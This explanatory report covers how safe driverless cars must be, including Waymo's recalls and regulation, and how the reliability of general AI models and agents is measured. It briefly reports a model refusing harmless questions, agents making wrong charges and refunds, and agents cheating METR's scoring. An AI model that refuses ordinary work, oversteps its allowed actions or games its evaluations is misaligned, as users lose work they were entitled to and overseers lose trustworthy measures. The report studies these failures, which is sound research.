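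Both November recalls covered 4,488 cars, apparently the entire driverless fleet. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned what Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, called manual traffic control. The cars did not always stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Waymo had apparently corrected this problem before filing the recall. It had no software fix for the closed lanes at the end of November, and was keeping the cars off freeways in the interim.

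The ban was still in place in early December 2026. Waymo's cars continue to carry passengers on surface streets, and the company is testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. To get the ban lifted, it must show that its system can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other freeway hazards. California has set no date for a decision. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit in the California incidents.

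### Remote assistance and power cuts

Waymo's remote staff can often solve a problem like a blocked street in a few seconds by advising a car while its software keeps driving. Waymo says this help is part of why it can expand safely, and that an outside audit found its remote assistance consistent with good industry practice.

Remote assistance works only when four conditions hold:

- The software realises that it needs help.
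- The car can stay safe while it waits.
- A connection and a member of staff are available.
- That person can see enough to give the right advice.

The school-bus failures show why the software's own decisions matter most. The software had determined that the car should move, so nothing obvious would have prompted it to request remote help. The same problem arises when a car fails to recognise a construction zone. Remote help works well when the software detects its own uncertainty, but it doesn't catch mistakes the software makes with high confidence.

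Waiting is fairly safe on a quiet street, where a car can stop for a minute and at worst delay the people behind it. On a freeway, the car covers about 30 metres every second, and stopping in a live lane is itself dangerous. This limits what Waymo's June change could achieve, since by the time remote staff help a car leave a construction zone, it has already driven in among the workers.

Staffing is a problem mainly when many cars need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each need help once every two hours, and each request takes a minute to answer. About eight people working without a break could handle that. If a power cut turns off the traffic lights and each car needs help ten times an hour, the fleet needs about 167 people.

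This is roughly what went wrong during San Francisco's power cut in December 2025. Paoletto (2026) notes in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that videos showed cars stopped at intersections. Each waiting car can also block others, which may then need help too.

A power cut can also damage the mobile network, so the connection may fail when demand is highest, as it did for Cruise's group of 20 cars. A company can hire spare staff for emergencies, but paying 167 people to be on call for an event that may happen once a year would use up much of the money saved by having no drivers. A more lasting solution is software that needs less help in the situations most likely to affect a whole city.

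Crash rates capture little of this. They include collisions with a stopped Waymo but not the delays it causes to ambulances, so a fleet could have an excellent injury record and still make an emergency in the city worse.

### Better on average, worse at simple things

In 2019, one of Brooks's readers argued that a car can be safer than people on average just by avoiding their common mistakes, and Waymo's record supports this. Its cars avoid the crashes people cause by drinking or looking at a phone, and they seldom misjudge a gap at a junction. But they can still do worse than almost any human driver when a police officer raises a hand to stop them.

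Such a driver is hard to imagine, because human abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who never made a careless mistake in a lifetime of city driving would surely also understand what a row of cones means. For software, looking in every direction at once and understanding why a lane is closed are separate skills, and success at the first is poor evidence of the second. Passengers, regulators and other drivers can easily make the mistake of treating a good crash record as proof of general competence.

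Waymo's average injury-crash rate depends little on these failures. Waymo had 37 in all: 24 known entries into closed lanes, 12 school-bus citations and one flooded road. None is known to have injured anyone. If each had caused an injury crash, the fleet would have had 220 such crashes instead of 183, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen from 82% to about 79%. This calculation ignores the fact that the published comparison excludes freeways.

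If each of these failures had caused a serious injury, however, the count of serious crashes would have been 40 instead of three, and the fleet's advantage would have fallen from 95% to 31%. A car driving at speed among road workers could easily seriously injure someone. So the fleet's excellent serious-injury record depends partly on these failures having been harmless.

That may be more than luck. A car that misunderstands a road closure can still detect a worker in front of it and brake. Waymo makes this argument about the school buses, pointing out that the systems for avoiding people kept working as the cars drove past. Waymo's very low rate of pedestrian injuries supports the argument.

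But 37 harmless failures are too few to prove it. By the 3/*n* rule, we can conclude only that the chance of an injury in each failure is probably below about 8%. The evidence is weaker than that because several cars often failed at the same place on the same day, so the failures weren't all independent.

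## How safe is safe enough: surveys, laws and standards

Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but they kept driving into closed freeway lanes after the company tried to fix the problem. Whether a fleet like that should stay on the road depends on the reliability threshold, the failure rate below which people will let a system operate. Some researchers would set the threshold by average harm and some by what the public says it wants. Others would require a fleet to meet several conditions instead of a single threshold.

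### Beating the average driver

The simplest rule lets driverless cars onto the market once they cause less harm than human drivers. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing cars that are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. Waiting never saved lives in the long run under any conditions they tried, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

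The following pair of scenarios is one example from the 500 possible futures that two researchers examined in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017).

| | Early release | Waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90% safer by 2035 | |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
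| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The first cars on sale account for very little of that difference. The number of lives saved in a year is roughly the number of road deaths, times the share of miles that driverless cars drive, times the improvement in safety. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Cars that were 10% safer and drove 5% of the miles would save about 185 lives a year, while cars that were 90% safer and drove 80% of the miles would save about 26,600. Early release saves more lives because it makes the second situation arrive sooner, so the result depends on how much selling the cars speeds up their improvement and adoption.

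The model can't be used to answer that question, because its user supplies the rates of improvement and adoption, along with the growth in traffic, the safety of ordinary cars and how far older driverless cars can be upgraded (Kalra and Groves, *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, 2017). The argument for fast improvement is that learned software gets better with experience, and small test fleets don't gain much experience. Koopman's heavy tail ceiling is a reason to doubt this, since even a billion miles may barely help if there are enough rare hazards. But slow learning isn't a reason to wait, because a test fleet would learn even more slowly.

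*The Enemy of Good* says that waiting for nearly perfect self-driving cars would lead to few or no extra deaths only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which it calls implausible. Waymo's record makes this seem less implausible, because the company achieved its low injury-crash rate, at least on surface streets, with only about 4,500 cars.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody can check whether a new car is 10% safer than human drivers, because by Kalra and Paddock's figures, confirming a 10% lower death rate would take well over 11 billion miles of driving. A regulator who approved cars at that threshold could easily approve some that were more dangerous than human drivers. RAND acknowledges that there was no accepted way to measure whether a car had reached the threshold. Kalra also warned that one crash could provoke a backlash that stopped the industry, and suggested a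 threshold somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, but RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the study.

Under a rule based on average harm, Waymo's entries into closed lanes matter only if they hurt people. None has so far, so the fleet would pass easily.

### How much safety people ask for

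Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China about the risks they would accept from either human-driven or self-driving vehicles. Each participant rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, on a four-point scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers used these ratings to infer how safe self-driving vehicles should be. They worked out how acceptance fell as the risk rose for each type of vehicle, then compared the risks that equal shares of the two groups would accept. Self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally acceptable.

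Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, got a similar result from 549 people in South Korea. They also compared the answers with the actual risk in each country:

| Road deaths per million people per year | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths | 188 | 85 |
| Level that half of participants accept from human drivers | 2.1 | 10 |
| Level that half of participants accept from self-driving vehicles | 0.5 | 2.2 |

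The Chinese participants would therefore accept ordinary driving only if it became about 90 times as safe. People put up with the real risk because they need to travel, so these absolute levels are a poor guide to what they will tolerate. The ratio between the levels for human-driven and self-driving vehicles is more informative, because both groups rated the same list of risks. For injuries, that ratio was 2.4 in China and 4.0 in South Korea. Waymo's fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, which makes it about 5.6 times as safe, so it would meet the relative standard but fall far short of the absolute one.

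Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans more directly how much safer than the average human driver an Uber or Lyft would have to be before they would ride in it. Half answered for a self-driving car and half for a car with a human driver. The scale ran from 0% (as many accidents as the average driver) to 100% (no accidents at all). Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer, the level at which RAND's early-release policy would allow sales. At 75% or 90% safer, fewer people would ride in a self-driving car than with an equally safe human driver.

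One possible reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median participant thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. That doesn't prove overconfidence, because if a few dangerous drivers cause a large share of crashes, most people really are safer than average. In a second survey, the researchers instead asked 896 people how their safety ranked among American drivers. Half claimed to be safer than at least 76% of drivers, which can't be true of half the population.

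In a third study, the researchers told half of the 1,925 participants about this bias. Those participants lowered their average rating of themselves from the 73rd percentile to the 61st and demanded less of human drivers, but not measurably less of self-driving cars. Overconfidence is therefore probably not the main reason for the high demands. The study ran two months after the Uber crash in Tempe, which may have made people warier of the software.

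Surveys that word the question differently give more favourable results. *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, by Suraci, describes a December 2024 survey that asked 1,000 British people to compare driverless cars with a "competent and careful human driver". Only 3.7% would use a driverless car that was slightly less safe than such a driver, but 36.8% would use one that was equally safe, 56.5% one that was slightly safer, and about three-quarters one that was much safer. In a second survey, in February 2025, support for introducing the cars widely almost doubled if they were expected to reduce deaths and serious injuries by 10% instead of leaving them unchanged.

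For all these answers, researchers told people how safe a hypothetical car was, but real passengers have to decide whose safety claims to believe. Most of the questions were also about riding in a car, not about allowing it on the road. Someone who would never get into a driverless taxi might be willing to share a street with one, and pedestrians are exposed to its mistakes without choosing to be.

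None of the surveys included a question about a car that is safe on average but keeps making a known mistake. The nearest evidence is the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026), which reports on workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. The participants mostly judged drivers by behaviour, such as anticipating hazards, and paid little attention to casualty statistics. They agreed that arriving without incident isn't good enough if the driver breaks rules on the way, so a car that drove in a closed lane would not meet their standard.

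One participant in Leicester disagreed with holding the cars to a stricter standard, arguing that people get some leniency after an accident and automated cars should too. The sample was small and the researchers did not try to make it representative, so the study shows the reasons people give but not how common those reasons are.

### Several conditions at once

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that good average performance can't make up for negligent driving or for risk shifted onto vulnerable people. They treat safety as a set of constraints, and a car that violates any one of them is not acceptably safe, however well it does on the others. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, gives examples of what the constraints could be:

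- no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles cause
- crash avoidance as good as a competent professional driver's
- no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users
- no unresolved defect of the kind that would lead to a recall
- obedience to road rules, except where a reasonable driver would depart from them
- no behaviour that could cost a human driver their licence

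He adds that companies should follow the industry's own safety standards, and that robotaxis shouldn't make the whole transport system more dangerous, for example by drawing passengers away from safer buses and trains.

To show why an average is not enough, Koopman imagines that driverless cars replace all human drivers and cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that everyone killed is a child in a school-zone crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He expects the public would not accept this, even though 30,000 fewer people would die. In a milder version, robotaxi passengers never die but pedestrian deaths triple from their 2022 level, to about 22,600. Total deaths would still fall by almost half, but people too poor to ride in the cars would face much more danger than before.

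Koopman and Widen also consider a car that rolls through stop signs when the junction looks clear. Even if a study found that this prevented rear-end collisions and reduced total harm, the company would still be automating a breach of traffic law. It would probably be liable if the car hit a pedestrian it hadn't detected.

The conditions about defects and average harm cover different dangers. American recalls usually target a specific fault. Koopman points out that a fleet that drove like an average 18-year-old could make the roads more dangerous without any fault a regulator could identify. Waymo's fleet, by contrast, does well on average harm but failed the condition about defects, because in late November 2026 it had an open recall for entering closed freeway lanes, with no software fix.

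### The cost of strict conditions

The obvious objection to keeping a safer car off the road is that people will drive those miles themselves. By Waymo's figures, its fleet has about 20 fewer serious-injury crashes per 100 million miles than human drivers would. If California had banned the cars from all roads until Waymo fixed the closed-lane problem, human drivers might have had those extra crashes at that rate, while the ban would have prevented failures that had not yet hurt anyone. Nobody could identify which people were hurt because of the ban, but their injuries would be as real as a road worker's.

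Koopman accepts some of this loss of life. He thinks public acceptance will begin with cars that save "potentially not-quite-as-many lives" but meet the other conditions. He bases this largely on a prediction, which he calls a guess, about how people would react to the deaths of schoolchildren. If the prediction is right, though, lax rules could also lead to deaths by provoking a public backlash that delays the cars. In RAND's example, a 20-year delay leads to about 520,000 additional deaths, and a backlash that delayed the cars for as long could do similar damage.

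His thought experiment is a better argument for repairing the cars than for banning them. A company that knew its cars were running red lights outside schools could concentrate on fixing that fault. The choice between the children and the 30,000 other lives arises only while no repair exists, and even then a regulator can often keep the cars away from the situations they handle badly.

California's freeway ban limited Waymo's cars to the surface streets where the company had measured their safety benefit. The ban probably leads to few extra deaths, and it removes the cars from the lanes where they endangered road workers. Such limits work well for faults tied to one kind of road, but they would have worked less well for Waymo's school-bus fault, because school buses use ordinary streets all over a city.

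### What the rules require

Governments have mostly avoided choosing a number for how safe self-driving cars must be. This table compares four sets of rules, using the UK government's public consultation on its draft safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), and Koopman and Widen's account of American rules and industry standards.

| Rules | Who decides | Main evidence before release | After a failure |
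|---|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The Secretary of State for Transport | Simulation, track tests and road trials | A regulator can demand data and impose sanctions, and an independent body can investigate |
| Draft UN regulation on automated driving | Vehicle approval authorities | The company's safety case, test methods and safety management | The company must monitor its cars and report on their performance |
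| US federal rules | The manufacturer, which certifies its own vehicles | Tests of specific safety features, designed mainly for conventional cars | NHTSA can investigate and require a recall |
| UL 4600, an industry standard | The company that writes the safety case | A structured argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe | The company uses data from the road to find and reduce the risk |

NHTSA, the US federal regulator, looks for violations of its standards and for defects that create an unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen note that it has not historically considered a vehicle's net effect on safety. This approach is almost the opposite of an average-harm rule. Waymo can face recalls despite a low crash rate, and a company with a worse rate may avoid them if investigators can't find a pattern. States can add their own controls, as California does with its permits for driverless cars.

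Under the UK Act, a self-driving vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" on its own (Lewis Silkin, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The principles for judging this must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that British roads are safer with them than without them. The government published ten draft principles in June 2026 and plans to put them to Parliament in 2027 (Musa, *UK government unveils 10 draft safety principles for self-driving vehicle authorization*, 2026).

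The draft principles resemble Koopman's list. They would require cars to obey traffic law, including temporary restrictions at roadworks, to follow instructions from the emergency services, and to avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group. A fleet that kept entering closed lanes would not meet these requirements. But the Secretary of State need only "have particular regard" to the principles, so a minister could still authorise a car that did badly on one of them.

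"Careful and competent" is a higher standard than "average", because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The draft says that any comparison with human drivers should be with those who are sober, attentive and law-abiding, but according to Waymo, no crash rate exists for such drivers.

The UK government decided against a numerical target, partly because too few driverless cars operate in Britain to produce enough data, the human benchmark is uncertain, and crash figures become available only after a car is authorised. It also rejected a standard higher than "careful and competent", arguing that this would go beyond the UN regulation and delay both the cars and their safety benefits. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents had supported the "careful and competent" standard and 39% opposed it.

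Officials instead plan to judge how the cars behave, much as an examiner judges a learner driver. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar test for automated lane-keeping. The test would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

The UK government expects cars that behave like careful drivers in its assessment to be as safe as careful drivers on the road. Such an assessment is weaker evidence of safety for software than for a human learner, because a car that handles junctions well may still misread a row of cones. Safety will therefore depend heavily on monitoring after release, including the annual report on the fleet's performance that the Secretary of State must publish.

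### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It is central to UL 4600, a safety standard written specifically for autonomous vehicles.

Koopman and Widen explain that two older standards are narrower. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, and in practice engineers use it to reduce each hazard separately. ISO 21448 covers cars that work as designed but have inadequate sensors or incomplete specifications. It assumes that engineers can find enough of the unknown hazards before release. UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle, and it allows for surprises after release. UL 4600 requires companies to track measures called safety performance indicators and use what they learn on the road to improve the car.

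Suppose a company's safety case includes the claim that its cars stay out of closed freeway lanes. The company supports this with simulations and track tests, and chooses an indicator of no more than one entry per 10 million freeway miles. If the cars then enter closed lanes three times in the first million miles, the claim is in serious doubt, even if nobody is hurt and the overall crash rate is excellent. The company would need to repair the software or keep the cars off freeways until it could defend the claim again. Indicators like this let engineers act on a repeated failure before it injures someone.

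UL 4600 lets the author of the safety case define "safe". A company could choose a definition based mainly on average harm and leave out closed lanes. Koopman and Widen would change the definition so that a safety case must show that the car meets every safety constraint, including those set by people outside the company. That would help only if companies used the standard, and Koopman complains that carmakers, unlike companies in other industries, are not in practice expected to follow their industry's own safety standards.

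Outside review is another safeguard. Participants in the Department for Transport workshops said they distrusted information directly from manufacturers, and put most trust in independent certification and real-world safety data. The draft UN regulation would make a safety case part of official approval, so an authority could challenge the company's argument before the cars went on sale. The UK government expects the regulation to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopt it.

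## How reliable general-purpose AI systems are, as measured

General-purpose AI has no common measure of reliability like a driverless car's crashes per mile, because people use the same model to write code, read charts and book flights. Most of these systems are large language models (networks trained mainly on text) or agents (language models that can act through tools such as web browsers). Researchers test them by setting many tasks and counting the successes. The results depend heavily on whether a system has to succeed on every try or only one of several.

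### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that people find easy. One question requires counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and another requires naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and those within a group differ only in details such as names or layout.

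Each model answered every question six times. If it was right *c* times, the researchers calculated the chance that four answers picked at random from the six would all be correct. A single wrong answer lowers that chance to one in three. They then multiplied the chances for the four questions in a group, which gives the probability of 16 correct answers out of 16. These are the results for five of the models:

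| Model | Correct on one try | At least one of 16 correct | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% when all 16 answers had to be correct. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 points below GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points below it on the second. Some of that gap comes from Opus refusing harmless questions, which lowered its score by 4.4 points.

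If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes fell at random, a 97.8% chance of success on each try would give only a 70% chance of 16 correct answers in a row. It did much better because most of its mistakes were on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong, so asking one of those questions again is unlikely to help. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from questions that it got right only some of the time.

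But a model that failed one question usually did well on the others in the same group. In one group about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same question. The models answered that question wrong 78 times out of 108, but the other three only 11 times out of 324 combined. So someone who has watched a model solve three nearly identical problems can't be sure it will solve the fourth.

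About 73% of the wrong answers were errors in interpreting images, most often misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting objects. An AI model assigned these causes, and a second model agreed with it in 84% of cases. Letting a model reason for longer helped little on visual questions. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning lowered its score for consistent success from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual ones.

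These scores probably exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People working without calculators or other aids answered 90.8% of the groups' original questions correctly, which is below the best models' scores on one try, even after the researchers had dropped every group whose original question fewer than three out of four people could solve. No person answered the same question repeatedly, so the test can't show whether people are more consistent than the models.

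### Reliability of agents

An agent can fail in more ways than a model answering a question, because it takes a series of actions, some of which can't be undone. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divided reliability into four properties, which they assessed with twelve measures. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and the part of τ-bench they used has 26 tasks in airline customer service.

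| Property | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run each task five times and compare outcomes, actions and costs | Low in every model; small models were often as consistent as large ones, or more so |
| Robustness | Reword the instructions, change data formats or make tools fail | Most agents coped with faulty tools and new formats, but many did worse after rewording |
| Predictability | Compare each agent's stated confidence with its results | Confidence now matches average success better, but on GAIA it still doesn't separate successes from failures well |
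| Safety | Use an AI judge to look for broken rules | Newer models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

Rabanser and colleagues concluded that two years of rapid progress in accuracy had brought only small gains in overall reliability. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The researchers left safety out of the overall score because an average would hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

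The conclusion depends partly on how they defined consistency of outcome. For a task on which an agent succeeds in a proportion *p* of its runs, the score is:

consistency = (2*p* − 1)²

An agent that always succeeds scores 1 for consistency, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The researchers chose this formula to separate reliability from ability, which it does, but it can also make progress look like decline. If a new model succeeds four times out of five at a task its predecessor always failed, it scores 0.36 on that task where its predecessor scored 1, even though most users would prefer the new model.

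Errors in a test also limit what it can measure. Earlier researchers had found mistakes in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Removing the faulty tasks raised the agents' accuracy and made their confidence seem more justified, since an agent that is rightly sure of its answer looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. If one task in 100 has a wrong answer key, the test can't confirm that an agent is 99.9% reliable.

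The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are older than those that lead in *Humanity's First Exam*, so the latest models may be more consistent as agents than these results suggest.

### How errors add up over long tasks

If an agent has an independent probability *p* of succeeding at each step, its chance of completing *k* steps without a failure is *pᵏ*. An agent with 99% success per step has about a 90% chance of completing 10 steps, 37% for 100 and 0.004% for 1,000. To have a 99% chance of completing 1,000 steps, it needs about 99.999% success per step. By the 3/*n* rule, confirming that rate would take about 300,000 test steps without a failure.

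This calculation often gives too low a chance of success, because it treats every mistake as final. A programming agent can run its code, see an error message and try again. If it makes a mistake in 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of those mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps is about 90%, not 37%.

The steps in a real task aren't independent either. An agent may get all of them right or all of them wrong, depending on whether it understood its instructions. So agents complete long tasks more often than one would predict by multiplying the success rates of the steps, just as GPT-6.2 Astra gave 16 correct answers more often than it would have if its mistakes had been random. Researchers therefore have to measure reliability on long tasks directly.

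### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that an agent can complete. It pays skilled people to do software tasks and records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve relating each agent's chance of success, *p*, to the human time, *t*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

A more capable agent has a higher α, and β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

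In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns against reading the time horizon as the length of time an agent can work alone. An agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a task that takes people two hours in a few minutes. The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks rather than the chance of success on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

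The length of task that AI models can complete has grown very quickly since then. METR published its latest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months.

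The models did worse when a task required judgment and no program could check the result. METR had them design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The trend in METR's time horizons is better established than any single horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by no more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Earlier that year, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, and the correction lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons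 by up to 20%.

Scoring decisions can matter even more. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives the model's horizon as 11.3 hours if METR counts cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts cheating as success. The lower figure is a better guide to reliability, because an agent that tricks the scoring program hasn't completed the task.

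### The half-life model

A 50% success rate is far too low for many uses. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to work out how long a task an agent could complete more reliably. Suppose the agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive substance decays. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is:

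*S*(*t*) = (1/2)^(*t*/*h*)

Setting *S*(*t*) to 0.99 gives *t* = *h* × ln 0.99/ln 0.5, or about *h*/69. An agent with a 50% horizon of one 40-hour working week would then have a 99% success rate only on tasks of about 35 minutes or less.

The model fitted METR's early data reasonably well, but a more flexible one has since replaced it. Hamilton (2026) refitted the data with a Weibull distribution, which engineers and medical researchers use when the risk of failure changes over time:

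*S*(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/λ)*ᵏ*)

Here λ sets the general length of task the agent can manage, and *k* determines how the failure rate changes during a task. If *k* is 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If *k* is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that *k* was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. Ord accepted this result in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the assumption of a constant rate.

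One possible explanation is that agents recover from their mistakes or settle into a task, as Hamilton suggests. Another is that METR's tasks vary in difficulty for reasons that have little to do with length. If some tasks are almost impossible for an agent and others almost certain, many of its failures will be on short tasks, and the long tasks it completes will mostly be ones that suit it. The failure rate will then appear to fall with task length even if it stays constant within each task. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks and always failed on another third, which fits this explanation well.

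The choice of curve greatly affects the estimated horizon at high reliability. In August 2025 METR gave GPT-5 an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*, LessWrong). The next table shows the model's horizons at other reliability levels, calculated under each curve from its 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

| Assumption | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 44 minutes | 2 minutes |
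| METR's curve | 25 minutes | 29 seconds |
| Falling failure rate, with *k* = 0.6 | 21 minutes | 7 seconds |

The data don't yet show which curve is right. Hamilton compared METR's curve with the Weibull curve for 14 models, and each fitted better for seven of them. The curves differ little in the middle, where most of the evidence is, but widely at the ends. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

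METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the two curves at failure rates of around one in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) analyses METR's public data, which cover 228 tasks.

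Nguyen and Fithian found another problem with any simple conversion from one horizon to another. Among METR's tasks, those that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than those that take 2 minutes, although difficulty rises steadily outside that range. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. High-reliability horizons for current models may well lie in or near the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in ability or in the required success rate can change the horizon greatly.

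### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's driving AI for about five years, calls progress in reliability a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each extra nine removes nine-tenths of the remaining failures. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy said that each nine takes about the same amount of work, so a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the beginning. He gave a rough estimate that Tesla gained two or three nines while he was there, which is too imprecise to show whether each nine took equal work.

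Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as work. If work means the number of repairs, the claim fits one of Butler and Finelli's experimental programs well. Each repair cut that program's failure rate to about a quarter, so each nine (a tenfold cut in the failure rate) took about 1.7 repairs, however reliable the program already was. But each repair also made the wait for the next failure about four times longer, so the claim doesn't fit if work means testing time.

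Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, usually takes far more testing than the one before. In the command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini studied, total testing time grew faster than the average time between failures. At that pace, making the system ten times more reliable would take more than ten times as much testing as it had already had.

The trend in time horizons gives some support to a different version of the claim, that each nine takes the same amount of time. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon has. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, the chance of failing a short task halves whenever the horizon doubles. A nine then takes 3.3 doublings, or a year at the latest pace. If the failure rate falls during the task, with *k* = 0.6, a nine takes 5.5 doublings,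 or about 20 months. Each nine takes the same time in both cases, but it has not taken the same effort, because AI companies' spending has grown rapidly. Both figures also depend on a part of the curve that nobody has measured.

Extra computation while a model is answering has diminishing returns. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 55.0% of the easy questions correctly on one try without written reasoning. With about 1,000 tokens of reasoning (a token is a short piece of text), it answered 81.3% correctly, and with about 3,500, 83.8%. Gemini 4 Neon did no better with 9,852 tokens than with 787. More reasoning can correct an arithmetic error, but it can't do much if the model has miscounted objects, such as mugs.

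Hamilton considers going from 99.9% to 99.99% a huge jump in many fields, and the testing evidence supports this view. Karpathy's rule is more useful for warning people impressed by a demonstration than for predicting when a system will be ready.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Some failures are too rare to show up in an ordinary test but almost certain to happen once millions of people use a model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) introduces a way to predict such failures from a small sample.

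Researchers estimate the probability that the model will produce the unwanted behaviour in response to each test request. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so they can work out the chance of a particular reply even if the model has never given it. For broader kinds of behaviour, they can sample many replies to the same request.

They then look at the riskiest requests and how the highest probability rises as the sample grows. They convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest score should rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. Extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger number of requests.

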